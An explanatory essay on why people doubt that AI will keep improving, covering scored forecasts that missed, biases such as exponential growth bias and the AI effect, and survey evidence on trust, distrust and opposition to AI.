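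Speech recognition disappointed people for longer than almost any other AI technology. The American defence research agency funded a five-year project in the 1970s whose final system recognised about 1,000 words. In 1997 Bill Gates expected speech recognition to be good enough within ten years to become a standard way of using a computer, but ten years later nearly everybody still typed. A sceptic would have been right for some forty years, until deep learning brought rapid gains. In 2016 Microsoft reported that its system matched professional transcribers on recorded telephone conversations.

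Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, made a different kind of mistake when he said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though it might take ten. Both periods have now passed. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in radiology, and radiologists were among the best-paid doctors. That year Hinton said he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the reading of images.

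Hinton wasn't far off about image reading. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 29 percent more cancers than ordinary screening and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. But radiologists also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility for a diagnosis. Hinton expected the technology too soon, and following his advice about the profession would have left hospitals short of staff.

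### Forecasts that someone has scored

Most of these examples are famous because they were dramatic. A fairer test is to collect numerical forecasts before anyone knows the answer, then check them all. In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt did this with a contest for paid forecasters. One question was about MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, on which the best AI scored 6.9 percent at the time. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 12.7 percent by the end of June 2022. It reached 50.3 percent, which they had not expected before 2025.

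The score came from Minerva, a language model that Google had trained further on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics. It wrote out its working, attempted each problem many times and gave the most common answer. Together, these fairly ordinary methods produced about as much progress as had been expected over three years.

The forecasters also guessed too low on a broad test of academic knowledge, predicting 57.1 percent when the actual score was 67.5 percent. But they guessed too high on a test of whether image classifiers can withstand attempts to fool them.

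The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel more recently made a similar error about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. The best models had solved none of them in mid-2025. The panel's median forecast was that the best model would solve 14 percent in 2026, and it solved 33 percent. The institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

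A well-known forecast of rapid progress, by contrast, was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, describes AI taking over AI research and becoming superhuman by the end of 2027. The group later checked its predictions and found that progress had been about 65 to 75 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become 44 to 51 months, and the scenario would end between late 2028 and mid-2029. This estimate is rough because the scenario relies on progress speeding up towards the end, which has not yet been tested.

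The errors are in opposite directions, partly because different people made the forecasts. Steinhardt's contestants and the institute's panel forecast single benchmarks, which developers can target once they become well known. *AI 2027* was written by people who were already among the most bullish in the field, and it forecast a long series of events in which a delay to any one delays the rest.

### How much can old failures tell us?

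In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke collected confident statements by experts that flight and space travel were impossible. He drew from them the rule that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says it is impossible. People often quote this rule against AI sceptics.

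Clarke's examples aren't a fair sample, because people are more likely to retell claims of impossibility that proved wrong, such as an astronomer's dismissal of space travel shortly before the first satellite, than ones that proved correct. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or methods of squaring the circle with ruler and compasses. It was right about both, although it was relying partly on its judgement, since mathematicians didn't prove that squaring the circle was impossible until 1882. Predicting that something will happen because it is possible can also lead to mistakes. Clarke's own chart of the future had people colonising other planets by about 2000.

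The same bias affects the history of AI. Nobody has a complete list of past claims about its limits, so we can't work out what share of them failed, or use a few famous failures to estimate how often optimists are right. It is safer to look at what went wrong in each case. Minsky and Papert were right about one-layer networks, Lighthill was right about programs that search through combinations, and the reports about Orion were right about pretraining. Each time, somebody wrongly extended a sound finding about one method to methods that nobody had yet tried or developed properly.

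Sceptics who name a method and a date therefore have much better precedents than those who say that AI in general has reached its limit. The general claim has failed many times, but it could still be true next time. The record doesn't prove optimists right either. Speech recognition did arrive, but too late for a company that had staked its future on Gates's date.

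## What psychological reasons lead people to doubt further gains?

Many of those failed predictions came from people who knew what existing machines could do and assumed later ones would be much the same. Turing (1950) described this habit in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, along with another reason people resist the idea of a thinking machine.

Turing called the other reason the "heads in the sand" objection. People who hold it think the consequences of thinking machines would be dreadful, so they hope and believe that machines can't think. Turing thought few people say this openly but it affects most who consider the question, because we like to think of ourselves as superior to the rest of creation. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, because they value thinking more than others do. He didn't try to refute the objection, and suggested that consolation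 would be more appropriate.

People may also doubt further gains because they generalise from past machines. People told Turing that no machine could ever do certain things, such as learn from experience or do something really new, usually without giving a reason. He suspected that they were drawing on the thousands of machines they had seen, each of which did one narrow job and was useless for anything slightly different. Generalising often works, as when a burnt child learns to fear fire, but it also leads English children to decide that everybody speaks English and that it's silly to learn French. Turing attributed many of the machines' limitations to their tiny storage. Until shortly before he wrote, a machine that could store even a thousand digits was very rare, so nobody could infer much from experience about one that stored a billion.

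Turing had no experiments to support either explanation. Psychologists have since tested several related ideas, though mostly on subjects other than AI.

### A doubling every four months

Suppose a measure of AI capability starts at 1 and doubles every four months, which is close to the recent pace of METR's time horizon. After four months it has reached 2. Someone who extends this first step in a straight line will add 1 every four months, expecting 4 after a year and 7 after two years, but the measure will reach 8 and then 64. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias.

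In a classic experiment, *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution that read 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in the years from 1970 to 1974, and asked for an intuitive guess at its value in 1979. The index was multiplying by about 2.7 each year, which would take it to about 22,000. Ninety percent of the subjects guessed less than half of that, and in some of the tests two-thirds guessed less than a tenth.

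The guesses followed a pattern that Wagenaar and Timmers restated in a 1978 follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*. If a quantity grows by a factor of e^b each period, people continue the series as though the factor were about e^(βb), where β is typically below 0.2. The formula also has a second number, which is close to 1 and changes little. For the pollution index, b is 1, so with a β of 0.2, people would continue a series that grows by a factor of 2.7 each year as though the factor were 1.2. The table applies the same β to the AI example.

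| Time | True value | Straight-line guess | Guess with β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 64 | 7 | 2.3 |
| 3 years | 512 | 10 | 3.5 |

Wagenaar and Timmers also found that people guess no better when they see more points on the curve. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, they found that the error was considerably smaller when the series fell instead of rising. If that carries over to AI, people may judge progress better from the falling cost of a task than from a rising score.

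Education doesn't do much to protect people from the bias of underestimating exponential growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) tested university students in March 2020, when the news was full of exponential curves. They described growth to 111 of the students in doubling times and to the other 116 in growth rates. Both groups showed the bias, even though the students knew it existed. The students also greatly underestimated how much difference slower growth would make, but less so with doubling times.

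The bias also persists when people have money at stake. In *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), the economists Stango and Zinman used American surveys that had asked people about a loan for $1,000 worth of furniture. Someone who repays $1,200 in twelve equal monthly instalments may think the interest rate is 20 percent. It is about 35 percent a year, because the debt shrinks every month and the average amount owed is far below $1,000. They found that households with a stronger bias borrowed more and saved less, after accounting for many other differences between households.

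Nathan Meikle, who teaches business at the University of Kansas, has run the most direct test on AI. The University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* reports that people in his experiments tend to underestimate AI because of this bias. They also reject the unwelcome implications of rapid progress, even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves. The second result is more telling because it is inconsistent to reject what follows from one's own forecast, whereas someone who disagrees with a researcher about how fast AI will improve may be right.

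In the pollution experiment, the researchers chose an exponential curve, so they could mark every answer against it. Nobody can mark forecasts of AI progress over the next ten years this way. Forecasting researchers call the tendency to expect growth to slow "trend damping", and it is often sensible, since most exponential growth eventually turns into an S-curve. A low forecast for AI could come from bad arithmetic or from a reasonable view about chips and electricity, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

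Exponential growth bias could make someone expect slow progress, but it can't explain a belief that progress has ended, since even the worst guesses in the table rise every year. It also has little to do with measures that rise in roughly a straight line, such as Epoch's index.

### The end-of-history illusion

*The End of History Illusion* (2013), by the psychologists Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, describes something closer to a belief in an end point, though its subject is how people see themselves. In one study, more than 7,500 adults filled in a short personality questionnaire. Some then filled it in again as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to in ten years' time. At every age, people reported having changed more over the past decade than they expected to change over the next. The typical 30-year-old expected to change less by 40 than the typical 40-year-old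 remembered changing since 30.

People might exaggerate how much they have changed in the past. To check for this, the researchers compared the predictions with a long-running survey that had measured the same people's personalities twice, about ten years apart, and the predictions of change were still too low. In another study, people would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that was their favourite ten years ago perform now.

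Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson offer two explanations, and only the second could apply to AI. The first is that people like who they are now and don't want to believe they will change, but few people are that attached to a chatbot. The second is that people find it hard to imagine a different future self, and mistake this difficulty for evidence that the change is unlikely. Somebody who can't picture what a better language model would do might make the same mistake. This is plausible, but it is only a guess by analogy from a study of personality and concert tickets. Most adults have also watched phones and computers improve for their whole lives, so they might expect machines to keep changing even if they don't expect it of themselves.

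### The AI effect

Larry Tesler, a computer scientist, is usually credited with the remark that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". Once a program can play chess or read handwriting, people stop regarding the task as a sign of intelligence. This is known as the AI effect, and it makes progress hard to see. Turing had noticed part of it when he wrote that describing how a machine could do something impressive won't impress people much, because they will think the method "really rather base".

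The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin looked for a similar reaction in experiments. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) recounts that they got the idea when the program AlphaGo was beating the best human Go players, and people who discussed it seemed defensive and kept turning to what AI still couldn't do.

Santoro and Monin listed 20 human attributes. AI can also do ten of them to some extent, such as using logic, using language and recognising faces. The other ten, such as having a sense of humour, being moral and feeling love, seemed distinctive to humans. About 800 people read an article, half about the AI revolution and half about the remarkable attributes of trees, and then rated how essential each attribute is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive attributes as more essential than those who had read about trees did. Further experiments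 had the same result, and the whole series involved 5,111 people.

Santoro and Monin had also predicted that people would downgrade the attributes that AI shares, but this didn't happen. Readers of the AI article considered logic just as essential to being human as readers of the tree article did. This counts against the usual account that people stop valuing an ability as soon as a machine acquires it. In these experiments, people put more weight on other attributes instead.

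Santoro and Monin also didn't ask what AI would be able to do in future. Someone can decide that love matters more than logic and still expect next year's models to be better at logic. The effect could help explain the human-level claim, since a person who keeps redefining the human level by whatever machines do worst will never see them reach it. But the effect doesn't give anyone a reason to think machines have stopped improving.

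People can change their criteria for intelligence without being biased. Researchers in the 1950s thought a program would need general intelligence to play chess well. Deep Blue later showed that it doesn't, so it was reasonable to drop chess as a test. Changing the criteria becomes special pleading only when critics do it after every success.

### What people conclude from a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people react when they see a computer program make mistakes. Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and had to rely on either a statistical model or a human forecaster. Before choosing, some watched the model make forecasts, some watched the human, and others watched both or neither. People who had seen the model's forecasts were less willing to rely on it, even when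 they had seen it beat the human. They also lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

These were simple statistical models, and reactions to modern AI may differ. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 American adults an AI tool that attempted ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents whenever it produced the right diagram. On average they bid 27 cents after seeing one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five.

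Errors put people off, but not by much. A tool that works nine times in ten earns an average of 45 cents per attempt, and one that works half the time earns 25 cents. Bids fell by only six cents, compared with this 20-cent drop in earnings. People didn't abandon the tool after a single error, but even then they bid cautiously, perhaps because success also depended on how well they described the diagram.

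The kind of mistake may matter more than the number. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how it had answered a different question and asked again. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 tasks and used them to train a program that predicts when people will change their minds. On average, the program predicts a 46 percent chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32 percent chance after a right one. For example, people are unlikely to revise their view of whether a model can handle a hard chemistry question if it gets a basic question about colours right, but they are more likely to if it gets the colour question wrong.

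Reacting more strongly to wrong answers than to right ones can be rational. If you expect a model to get nearly every easy question right, you learn almost nothing from a correct answer and a lot from a wrong one. But people judge which questions are easy by how hard they are for humans. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave an early version of ChatGPT 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82 percent of them right, compared with 67 percent for people, but its mistakes had no relation to how hard people found each problem. Participants asked to predict its answers still expected it to do worse on the problems that people find hard. They also lowered their estimates more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one.

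Dreyfuss and Raux then ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that gives advice to parents. They showed current and expecting parents real answers that were all useless because Dewey had misunderstood the question. Some of the misunderstandings were ones a person might make, and others were bizarre. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one would be the first kind of mistake, and advice on baby food would be the second.

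The bizarre answers reduced trust by 75 percent more, though they were no less helpful. When offered a link to the chatbot, Dewey, or a link to parenting articles, 39 percent of those who had seen the bizarre answers chose Dewey, compared with 49 percent of the others. Afterwards, 1.3 percent of the first group used Dewey, compared with 3.3 percent of the second. Yet parents rated a large majority of Dewey's answers as highly useful, so an odd mistake was a poor guide to its quality.

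Anthis and colleagues expected the same result with their diagrams but mostly didn't find it. People bid 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The researchers suggest that participants could easily see which diagrams the tool got wrong, and that people may accept a tool with strange weaknesses as long as they can predict them. In a further analysis, easy-task errors did seem to put off people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Those people have had the least chance to learn where AI fails, which could explain the result, but the researchers hadn't planned this comparison.

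People who think of an AI's intelligence as a single quantity can judge all of its abilities by one odd failure. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) finds that people expect an AI system's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. This assumption is reasonable for people, but it doesn't suit models that can do research mathematics and still misread clocks.

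But this way of thinking can also make people too confident. When ChatGPT solved a problem that people find hard, Dreyfuss and Raux's participants raised their estimates too much. Vafa and colleagues report that when mistakes have serious consequences, the largest models make people more overconfident than small ones do. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 1,237 people simple mental tasks. The participants predicted that AI would make them significantly faster, but it made no difference to their times.

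Whether someone underestimates or overestimates a system therefore depends a good deal on which results they happen to see. All of these studies also concern only the system in front of the participant. To get from "this chatbot makes stupid mistakes" to "no chatbot will ever stop making them", people must also do what Turing described and treat the machines they have seen as a fair sample of all machines.

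### Does fear change what people believe?

Turing's "heads in the sand" objection is a claim about motivated reasoning, or reaching a conclusion because you want it to be true. There is decent evidence that people do this on other subjects. In *Solution Aversion* (2014), the psychologists Campbell and Kay asked Americans whether they accepted a scientific forecast of how much temperatures would rise. They first told some participants that the remedy was government regulation, and others that it was the free market. Among Republicans, 22 percent accepted the forecast in the first group and 55 percent in the second. The remedy has no bearing on whether the forecast is right, so dislike of regulation seems to have affected their view of the facts.

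By analogy, a translator or programmer who would lose work to a better model might find reasons to doubt that one is coming. Meikle's second finding suggests something similar, because his participants resisted the unpleasant consequences of their own forecasts. But he was asking about the implications of progress, and a person can accept that AI will improve enormously while refusing to believe that they will lose their job to it.

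UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment whose result differs from what this theory might lead us to expect. In a March 2024 survey, Menon and Zhang told some participants that experts expected job-threatening AI in 2026, told others 2030 or 2060, and gave the rest no date. Participants who read that it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those who read that it was decades away.

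This is hard to interpret as a test of motivated doubt. Participants who read the 2026 date may have believed it and expected their own jobs to survive, or they may have dismissed it because it frightened them. Menon and Zhang measured worry, and both groups would have looked equally calm. If the threat never frightened participants, they also had little reason to be defensive.

The threat to people's self-image may also be weaker than it looks. In experiments published in 2019, Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni found that most people would rather see a worker replaced by another person than by a robot, but that this preference tended to reverse when they imagined losing their own job. The researchers argue that people compare themselves with other people, so losing out to a robot hurts their self-worth less. In their own account for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Santoro and Monin ask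 whether people who now use AI tools routinely still feel threatened by them.

Fear of AI could also have the opposite effect and lead people to expect more progress, because someone who is frightened may pay more attention to signs that AI is advancing. We can't say which effect is stronger without an experiment that makes people feel threatened and then asks them what AI will be able to do.

### Heavy users and everyone else

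People who rarely use AI tend to rate its abilities lower. In July 2026, YouGov asked 1,110 American adult citizens to compare AI with humans at three kinds of question. For questions that require factual knowledge, 44 percent said AI was better and 18 percent said it was worse. For complex reasoning, 33 percent said better and 28 percent worse, and for creativity, 25 percent said better and 37 percent worse. In all three areas, people who said they used AI a lot were more likely to rate it above humans than those who rarely or never used it.

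The obvious explanation is that people learn what AI can do by using it, but some may instead avoid using it because they already think it is useless. Politics could also account for some of the gap, since Republicans are more likely than Democrats both to use AI and to think it will be good for society. So could people's jobs, since a programmer works in a field where AI is strong and has more reason to use it than a roofer does.

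Heavy users could also be the ones who are mistaken. They may have grown used to checking AI's answers and forgotten how often they have to, or they may want to justify the money they spend on it. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, the people who expected AI to save them time would have overestimated it if nobody had timed them.

People's doubts probably also depend on which models they have used. The reader of Newport's post whose employer supplied only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 was judging AI by models that others had already surpassed. Many people are in a similar position because companies usually keep their best models for paying customers. Someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up may also be remembering a version that is years old.

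Epoch's index illustrates how misleading this can be. On the invented benchmark used earlier to explain the index, the best model of February 2024 would score about 1 percent and the best of November 2026 about 99 percent. A person who last tried AI in early 2024 might honestly report that it can't do such tasks.

Such a person's observation was accurate, and their only mistake is assuming that it still holds. This is probably the easiest of these mistakes to correct, because trying a current model takes a few minutes. To settle the question of cause, researchers could give a random half of a group of non-users a good model for a month, then ask both halves what they expect AI to be able to do in five years.

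### How much of this evidence is about future AI?

Most of the evidence comes from subjects other than AI. Wagenaar and Sagaria asked about pollution, Stango and Zinman studied loans, and Quoidbach and colleagues studied personality. The experiments that involve AI mainly test whether people trust or use a current system. Meikle's experiments come closest to directly testing what people expect from later systems.

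More direct evidence may come from *Anticipating AI* (Fossett et al., 2026), a registered experiment on beliefs about technological progress and decisions about what to learn. The registration lists an end date of 30 September 2026 and no results, and the researchers have withheld the study's description so that participants can't read it in advance.

Surveys show that these biases don't stop most people from expecting progress. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median member of the public, the median economist and the median employee of an AI company all expect substantial advances in AI capabilities by 2030. The biases could still lower those expectations, or they could strongly affect a minority. Survey averages can't distinguish between these possibilities or show whether people who think AI has peaked are more prone to any of these biases than other people.

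## What social reasons lead people to doubt further gains?

People also get their ideas about AI from the companies that sell it, from colleagues and political allies, and from their news feeds. Any of these could make someone doubt that AI will improve, even someone who is good at judging exponential growth and forgives a chatbot's odd mistakes.

### Who is making the promise?

Most announcements that AI is about to get much better come from companies that profit if people believe them. According to Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, Bender and Hanna see self-interest as a main cause of AI hype, as do Narayanan and Kapoor in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024).

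Much of the public also distrusts AI and the businesses that use it. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 percent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30 to 20 percent. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 58 percent of Americans had little or no trust in AI and 54 percent thought companies were investing too much in it.

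Americans trust AI companies even less than they trust the federal government on AI. Anthropic (2026) had YouGov survey nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and only 15 percent trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 20 percent who trusted the federal government and 43 percent who trusted independent experts. Anthropic is an AI company itself, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate this distrust. But heavy users are an exception. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that people who use AI several times a day trust the heads of AI companies more than they trust Congress, by 44 to 34 percent.

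These questions don't measure whether people believe the companies' claims about capability. Someone can think an AI company is irresponsible and still think its products are excellent. CBS News (2026) found that large majorities think AI companies promote AI to gain power and to replace human workers. Suspecting them of trying to replace workers makes little sense unless AI works fairly well.

It is still reasonable to discount claims from people with a stake in being believed. Suppose you think there is an even chance that a company's next model will be a big advance, and the company would announce a big advance 95 percent of the time if the model were one and 80 percent of the time if it weren't. After the announcement, your estimate should rise only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 percent. If the company were certain to make the announcement either way, your estimate shouldn't change.

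A company's boasts shouldn't lower your confidence in further gains unless you think companies boast more when they have nothing to show. That can happen, since a company short of money has more reason to boast, but you would need evidence about the particular company. People take distrust too far when they treat a company's interest in a claim as proof that the claim is false, or when they discount results that outsiders have checked, such as the scores that ARC Prize verifies. Distrust alone justifies ignoring the companies' promises, which leaves you with whatever you believed before. It doesn't support the strict claim, or even the weaker claim that progress will stall.

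Most people who distrust the AI industry probably think AI is advancing too quickly, which suggests that distrust does not usually lead people to doubt AI's progress. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60 percent of adults lacked confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, in the same Pew survey in which 63 percent said AI was advancing too quickly. At least 23 percent of adults must therefore have given both answers, which is nearly four in ten of the distrustful. The true share is probably much higher, because it would be 63 percent even if the two answers were unrelated, but no pollster seems to have published the actual overlap.

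The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports that in a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, only 5 percent of respondents thought organisations that represent their interests were leading the development of AI. Yet 51 percent said AI was advancing faster than they had expected.

These figures are all American, and Americans are unusually distrustful of AI. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) finds that distrust is concentrated almost entirely in the English-speaking developed world, while trust is high in Africa, South America and Asia. If distrust is an important cause of doubt, far fewer people in those regions should think that AI has peaked. A pollster could check this fairly cheaply.

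### Defending a profession

In 1983 the sociologist Thomas Gieryn used the term "boundary-work" for the way scientists describe science so as to keep authority and resources away from rivals. One of his examples was the Victorian physicist John Tyndall, who changed his description of science to suit the rival. Tyndall emphasised that science was practical and rested on observation when he argued against the clergy, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he compared it with engineering.

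Other professions also defend their fields by defining what counts as real expertise. If AI is the rival, we might expect writers or doctors to define good writing or good medicine by what AI does worst.

*Beyond Detection* (2026) gives a mild example from interviews with 14 academics about using AI in peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers before publication. Thirteen of the academics set limits on AI's role. They were generally happy for it to correct grammar, check for false references or help organise a review, but they wanted people to judge the paper.

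Some of their reasons were about capability, such as the claim that judging a paper takes a sensitivity to context that goes beyond patterns in training data. Others were about responsibility, such as the view that a human should make the final decision. A better model could prove the claims about capability wrong, but people could still want a human to decide even if the model were perfect, just as they might want a jury to decide a case even if a machine made fewer mistakes.

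People's sense of who they are also affects which work they keep from AI. In *Evaluating Machine Expertise* (2025), graduate students who saw themselves mainly as managers and those with artistic backgrounds both handed technical work to AI, but the first group kept the managerial work and the second kept the design. This looks like boundary-work, though people are also better at spotting flaws in their own field. A manager may accept code that a programmer would reject, so each group could honestly find AI least impressive at the work it knows best. One of the artistic students said they kept the creative work simply because they enjoyed it.

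Richard Susskind, who writes about technology and the professions, finds that professionals tend to believe AI can replace workers in other white-collar professions but not their own. He calls this "Not Us Thinking", according to Ethics Unwrapped. If lawyers think AI can replace accountants but not lawyers, and accountants think the reverse, at least one group is wrong. Susskind is drawing on his own experience of professionals and hasn't measured how common the belief is.

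Some people move the line between their work and AI's when the technology improves. *Concerns and Strategic Responses of Older Workers Navigating Generative AI* (2026) looks at people in "bridge" jobs between their main career and retirement. Those whose new job resembled their old career were particularly likely to draw a firm line between their expertise and AI's work. Others were more flexible, including one who had decided that AI was better at managing a software project from start to finish and planned to concentrate on designing the product.

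Highly educated people don't seem complacent either. In Anthropic's survey, people with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 percentage points more likely to worry about AI causing job losses than people with a high school education or less. But the question covered job losses in general, so respondents could have been thinking of jobs other than their own.

When boundary-work does affect beliefs about capability, it mostly leads people to believe the human-level claim about a single field. AI researchers are a partial exception, because they compete professionally with supporters of other methods. Supporters of symbolic AI benefited when people believed the method claim that neural networks had no future. Neither kind of rivalry gives anyone a reason to think that all of AI has stopped improving.

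### When opposition becomes disbelief

Someone who thinks AI companies exploit artists or damage the environment has a reason to oppose AI whether or not it works. They may be tempted to claim that it doesn't work, because then there are no benefits to weigh against the harm. In a group that opposes AI, praising a new model can also sound like siding with the companies, so people may keep their good experiences to themselves and mostly hear about each other's bad ones. This explanation is plausible, but the surveys provide only limited support for it.

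Many people dislike AI without thinking it performs badly. In Anthropic's survey, 75 percent of respondents said AI was at least as good as humans at research. Yet nearly half wanted no AI in their own work, even for the tasks at which they rated it most highly. Respondents were still more willing to use AI for tasks they thought it did well. Dislike may lead people to underrate AI, or a low opinion of its ability may lead them to dislike it, and we can't tell which from a single survey.

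Many Americans have moral doubts about AI and still expect a lot from it. A YouGov poll of 29 May to 1 June 2026 asked them about statements adapted from well-known people, without naming those people. Eighty-three percent agreed with one from Pope Leo XIV, that AI doesn't know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. Sixty-five percent agreed with one from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI will open up new ways of doing things that we can't even imagine today. At least 48 percent must therefore have agreed with both.

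Opposition to AI doesn't generally seem to make people think it less powerful. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports on a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 63 percent of Democrats and 47 percent of Republicans called AI bad for society. Democrats were also more likely to see a high risk of AI causing human extinction, by 40 to 24 percent. People who fear that are unlikely to believe that AI will never be more capable than today's chatbots.

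Democrats are also more likely than Republicans to think AI is moving too fast, with about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans saying so in Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). YouGov's poll provides some evidence in the other direction, though. Republicans were almost evenly split on whether AI reasons worse than people, while Democrats leaned towards saying that it does.

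A breakdown by age shows more clearly that dislike of AI and doubt about further gains do not always go together. The table gives figures from the ABC poll, Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and YouGov's poll, in that order.

| Opinion | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI is bad for society | 65% (under 30) | 53% (40 and over) |
| AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 47% (18 to 29) | 30% (65 and over) |
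| AI thinks and reasons worse than people | 38% (under 45) | 47% (45 and over) |

Younger adults are more hostile to AI in the first two rows, but they think more highly of its reasoning in the third. The pattern isn't perfectly consistent, since the polls use different age groups and YouGov also found that adults under 45 were more optimistic than older people about AI's effect on their own lives. But it doesn't suggest that people hostile to AI generally think it is weak.

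Opposition to data centres seems largely separate from the expectation that AI will do harm. In the Annenberg survey, 29 percent of people who had used AI many times in the past month or almost every day expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 54 percent of people who hadn't used it at all. But 60 percent of these heavy users opposed new data centres in their area, almost as many as the 64 percent of non-users. Between the spring and summer surveys, opposition among all adults rose by 12 points, while the share expecting AI to harm the country hardly changed.

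General feelings about AI can change within weeks. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who viewed AI favourably rose from 42 percent in September to 46 percent in early October, while the share who viewed it unfavourably fell from 51 to 45 percent. Probably few Americans changed their minds in that month about how capable AI could become.

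Political opposition therefore mainly makes people dislike AI, and perhaps makes them doubt a little what it can do now. It can also help make the stall claim true, because companies have less computing power if voters block data centres. Those voters would then have slowed AI down without believing that it had reached a limit.

### What gets attention

News organisations and social media reward strong claims on both sides. In 2023 Claire Robertson and colleagues published an analysis of experiments by the website Upworthy, which had shown readers different headlines for the same story. Each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 percent. The stories weren't about AI, but "AI will take your job" and "AI is a con" are both negative, so both should do well. A headline saying that the best models improved about as much as they did last year would attract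 few readers.

Headlines also leave out qualifications. Newport's headline, for example, made his question about a temporary stall sound much more like the strict claim. Media attention is probably the most likely of these social influences to produce the strict claim, because a writer or editor can create it by deleting a few words. People who see only the headline may then repeat the claim in good faith.

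Narayanan and Kapoor partly blame AI hype on the "illusory truth effect", in which people start to believe a claim because they keep hearing it. The effect should work just as well for the claim that AI has hit a wall.

Experts also gain from being definite. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist, collected forecasts from 284 political experts over many years and found that those most in demand with the media tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues. Confident people with one big idea make good guests, but they are slow to change their minds. AI pundits face similar pressure. Someone who has written a book calling AI a con would find it awkward to say that the latest model is excellent, and a company founder would find it at least as awkward to tell investors that the next model will be much like the last. These incentives help explain why people hold firm positions, but not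 which positions they hold. It counts in an expert's favour when they stand to lose something by being wrong, as Marcus would have in the bet he offered Musk.

Funny failures spread especially well, and they can hide progress almost completely. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million questions a day and makes a laughable mistake in one of every 10,000 answers. That gives people 10,000 mistakes a day to post. If the model becomes ten times as reliable, they still have 1,000, far more than anyone would look at. Somebody who judges AI by these posts would see no improvement and could sincerely conclude that progress had stalled.

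### The AI most people see

The clips often feature weak models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as saying that the company's free voice mode fumbles very simple questions in Instagram videos, while its top paid coding model can work coherently for an hour on restructuring a program. Willison adds that many people would expect the voice mode to be the smartest model. But when he wrote in April 2026, the voice mode gave April 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, and he describes it as a GPT-4o-era model. At the 14 points a year that Epoch has measured since late 2024, a model two years behind the best would trail it by 28 points, more than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

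Many people encounter AI mainly through cheap products. In the Pew survey described by Gottfried and colleagues, 60 percent of adults said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, while 49 percent used chatbots and 24 percent used them daily. A search company has to produce these summaries quickly and without charging for them, so it has good reason to use a small, cheap model. Benedict Evans, a technology analyst whom Willison quotes, says that at least 90 percent of ChatGPT's users don't pay. By contrast, Claude Fable 5.2 is among the most expensive models to run, and the public can't use Claude Mythos 5.

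People who use older AI models see the same improvements as everyone else, only later, as long as they stay the same number of years behind the best models. They will underestimate how good AI is, but they shouldn't think it has stopped improving. AI seems to stand still only when the delay keeps growing, as it does for someone whose employer never replaces an old model. That person has an understandable reason to believe progress has stalled, but only in the product they use.

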